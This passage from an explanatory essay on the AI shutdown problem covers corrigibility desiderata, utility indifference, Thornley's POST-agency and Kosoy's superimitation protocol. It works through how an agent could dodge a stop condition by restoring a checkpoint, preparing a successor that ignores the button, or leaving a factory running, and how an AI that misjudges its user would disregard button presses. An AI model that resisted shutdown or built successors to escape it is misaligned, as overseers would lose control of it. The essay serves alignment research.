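The earlier condition for stopping covers only histories that continue the one on which the agent stopped. If that history ends with the instruction "stop", an operator, or the agent itself, can restore a checkpoint from before the instruction and give the copy a different message. The copy's history doesn't continue the one that ended in "stop", so the agent still counts as stopped even though its program keeps running.

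A designer could close this gap by penalising every history that the universe has not already run. But if one program serves a thousand customers in separate conversations, every new message in any of them creates a new, penalised history. An agent that wanted to stop in one conversation would then have to want to stop in all of them.

Successors are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent loses 1 if it takes any step after reading "stop" and 0.5 if it leaves its task unfinished, and the instruction has a 0.4 chance of arriving halfway through. The agent will stop if the instruction arrives, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it has already written a different program that will finish the task, its expected loss is 0. It would therefore accept up to 0.2 in extra loss to prepare this successor, and it must do this before the instruction arrives, because writing code afterwards would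 count as running.

A successor whose code differs only cosmetically from the agent's would still count as the agent's program running. If the agent's beliefs tie the outputs of the two programs together, running one makes the other's outputs manifest as well. To avoid this, the successor has to do the work without revealing what the original would have done, as a program with a quite different design might. A designer could try to penalise every program that continues the agent's work, but would then need a general test for whether a program does so, and the test would have to avoid counting a human employee who takes over the task.

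Some effects need no successor. An agent that has already ordered a factory to start production can stop completely while the factory carries on.

### What designers have asked for

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the shutdown problem what has become its standard form. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. For an agent with a normal task and a shutdown button, they ask that the agent

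- shut down if the operators press the button;
- not prevent them from pressing it;
- not press it itself or otherwise cause anyone to press it;
- build only subagents and successors that also respond to the button;
- pursue its normal task the rest of the time.

None of these conditions mentions a program that runs nowhere. An agent that dislikes running violates the third and the last, because it tries to stop before doing any work. Having it dislike running only after it is told to shut down helps with both, but the agent can still satisfy that preference by leaving behind a successor that ignores the shutdown button.

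One proposal in *Corrigibility* is utility indifference, an idea due to Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors. The agent has one utility function for its normal task and a separate one for shutdown, and a correction makes the two cases equally attractive. Written with losses, where a is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button,

$$L=\begin{cases}L_N & \text{if nobody presses}\\ L_S+c(a) & \text{if someone presses,}\end{cases}$$

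$$c(a)=\mathbb E[L_N\mid \text{no press},a]-\mathbb E[L_S\mid \text{press},a].$$

The correction cancels whatever the agent would gain or lose from a press, so the agent has no reason to cause one, prevent one, or prepare for one. An agent that expects to be compensated for a bad outcome after a press won't use any resources to make sure that its successors obey the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their conditions.

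The construction works with any shutdown loss L_S, so a designer still has to decide what counts as shutdown. Suppose L_S is 1 if the agent's next step runs and 0 if it doesn't, and that the agent's expected loss without a press is 0.3. After a press, it can cut its own power with the switch that works nine times out of ten. The following calculation is ours.

| Transform | Correction | Cuts its power | Carries on |
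|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Original | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With the conservative transform, the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, but it strictly prefers to cut its power once someone has. With the original transform, it is indifferent both to the press and to obeying it, because the worst-case value of L_S is 1 whatever it does.

A designer who keeps the original transform can base L_S on issuing the stop command instead, but the operators then have to make sure the command cuts the power.

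### Agents that ignore how long they will run

Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between possible futures of the same length, where a future's length is the time until shutdown. If shutdown comes at noon either way, such an agent may prefer making ten paperclips to making five, but it has no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight. Thornley proves that an agent like this, if it also meets some other conditions, maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

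If the agent gave up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely, it would have one paperclip fewer however long it ran before shutdown, and nothing it counts as a gain. It therefore won't give up paperclips to delay shutdown or, for the same reason, to bring it forward. The proposal doesn't require the agent to value its program not running, and an agent of this kind has no reason to hunt down its backups to stay off.

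An IBP agent can't get this behaviour from its loss function alone. (This argument is ours.) Suppose it prefers outcome a to outcome b when it runs until midnight. To ignore the probability of a noon shutdown with outcome c, it would have to give both a and b the same loss as c, but then it couldn't prefer a to b. So anyone who wanted a physicalist agent of Thornley's kind would have to change how IBP scores policies, whichever bridge transform it used. They would also have to define "length" for cases where several computers run the agent for different lengths of time.

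### An AI that takes on its user's values

Kosoy's own alignment protocol doesn't ask the AI to value stopping. She first called it PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, then renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, and later Computational Superimitation. In Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of her research programme, superimitation means pursuing another agent's goals much better than that agent can. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI is supposed to

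1. identify all the agents;
2. pick out the one that is its user, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or several;
3. infer the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, evaluating each hypothesis with the utility function of its user. Kosoy stresses that these steps informally specify what the AI should optimise and are not an algorithm that anyone could run.

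To identify agents, the AI uses the bridge transform to find out which programs are running, and then measures how far each one behaves like an agent. A Cartesian version of the measure for a policy π is

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi':\,\mathbb E_{\pi'}[U]\ge \mathbb E_{\pi}[U]}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\Big).$$

K is the length of the shortest description of something. U is a candidate goal, and M is a candidate set of prior beliefs, used to calculate the expectations. The minimum is the length of the simplest policy that achieves the goal at least as well as π does. Suppose that any policy as good as π at some goal takes at least 500 bits to describe, while the goal and the beliefs together take 80. The score is then at least 420. If we attribute to a rock the goal of doing exactly what it does, the difference is roughly zero, because describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing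 the rock's behaviour.

The AI finds the user by looking for causal links between agents. Kosoy imagines it waking up in a room with one person, who can read everything it outputs and whom it can watch through a camera. This creates a short, tight causal loop between the AI and that person, and no other agent, early in the AI's history. The AI takes on the values the user had before its influence began, so it gains nothing by changing the user into someone easier to satisfy.

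Under this protocol, the AI's own running has no value in itself. If the user wants one server turned off and its logs examined, the AI can want exactly that, and the designer doesn't have to define shutdown in terms of manifest facts. But if the AI believes its user is better off with it running, it has a reason to resist being turned off.

In our own example, an AI has two hypotheses about its user. Under hypothesis A, the user wants the AI to continue, and presses the stop button by accident with probability 0.05. Under hypothesis B, the user wants it to stop, and presses the button with probability 0.95. The AI loses 1 if it responds to a press in the way the user doesn't want. If B has probability 0.2, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 from obeying a press and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 from ignoring it, so the AI obeys. If B has probability 0.02, the expected losses are 0.049 and 0.019,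 so the AI ignores the press. The two losses are equal when B has probability 0.05.

Kosoy suggests an extension in which the AI also infers each possible user's beliefs and finds a bargain among all the possible users, with the policy chosen earlier as the fallback. She adds this to allow a form of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, but it gives the user of hypothesis B little extra protection. If the fallback is to ignore the button, the user of hypothesis A already has what they want, so a bargain could change that policy only by offering them something in return.

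In the 2023 text, Kosoy considered making the AI an IBP agent bound by the monotonicity principle. Such an AI would ignore any negative value the user placed on running a computation, so it could not serve a user who wanted the AI's program to run nowhere.

### When the AI is wrong about its user

An off switch matters most when something has gone wrong with the AI, and under this protocol the same fault may affect its judgement about whether to obey. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises the concern that human biases may be so numerous and systematic that even a very capable framework would mistake some of them for values, with awful consequences. An AI that had done this would expect its user to approve of its actions, and if the user pressed the stop button, it would regard that as the user's error.

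How bad this is depends on whether the AI's prior still includes the truth. In the button example, suppose the user wants the AI to stop, but the AI gives hypothesis B a probability of 0.02. It ignores the first press. If the user presses again, and accidental presses are independent, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.95² = 0.018 from ignoring both presses and 0.98 × 0.05² = 0.002 from obeying, so the AI stops. But if the AI gives zero probability to the user wanting it to stop, it will treat every press as an accident, however many there are, and the user will need a switch that works without the AI's consent.

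The AI could also go wrong at an earlier step. A commenter under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* noted that some very effective agents may score low on the measure, because a short program can search for good actions by brute force. Kosoy agreed that this was important. She regards the published measure as a toy model and expects a realistic one to account for computing time. A threshold that is too low is also dangerous, because the AI might mistake the values of another agent in the room for the user's. Kosoy compares this danger to *The Fly*, in which a scientist tests a teleporter without noticing that an insect is inside with him.

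Her main answer is to aim for a proof that such errors won't happen. She counts an AI as aligned if it maximises the user's expected utility, calculated using the user's own beliefs. She argues that someone choosing which AI to run would want one like this because, given their current beliefs, they would expect any other to do worse. An AI that starts from the user's beliefs can still come to know more than the user by gathering more evidence.

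For an AI to start from the user's beliefs, though, the two must agree about physics. Kosoy conjectures that two IBP agents in the same universe will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Cartesian agents might not, because each has a prior about its own observations. The conjecture is informal, and Kosoy says it is unclear whether humans are IBP agents. The conjecture also covers only beliefs about the world, so an AI could agree with its user about all the physical facts and still misread what the user wants.

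This protocol is not meant to produce corrigibility. Kosoy thinks corrigibility is not an especially natural concept and is therefore hard to formalise and build, though she thinks some weak versions may be feasible. Her criterion gives the user what they want if its assumptions hold. But Soares and colleagues wanted a button that works even when the designers have made a mistake, and a proof doesn't cover cases where its assumptions are false.

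Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, defends the protocol in another comment on the survey, saying that it gives the AI an "unhackable pointer to human values". He sees it mainly as a proof of concept and expects better ideas to follow. His defence addresses whether an AI could tamper with the source of its values, but an AI with an unhackable pointer to the right person could still draw the wrong conclusions about them.

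When asked about the danger of building a superintelligence on assumptions that few people understand, Kosoy said she hopes to build one on this protocol or a descendant of it, but only once the theory is far more developed. She wants researchers to reduce the assumptions to a simple core, check them against physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and test them on scaled-down models, using interpretability tools to see what the models compute internally. Her group would support a global moratorium that applied to its own work. Without one, the group does not promise to wait for academic consensus, because she expects other projects to build unaligned systems first.
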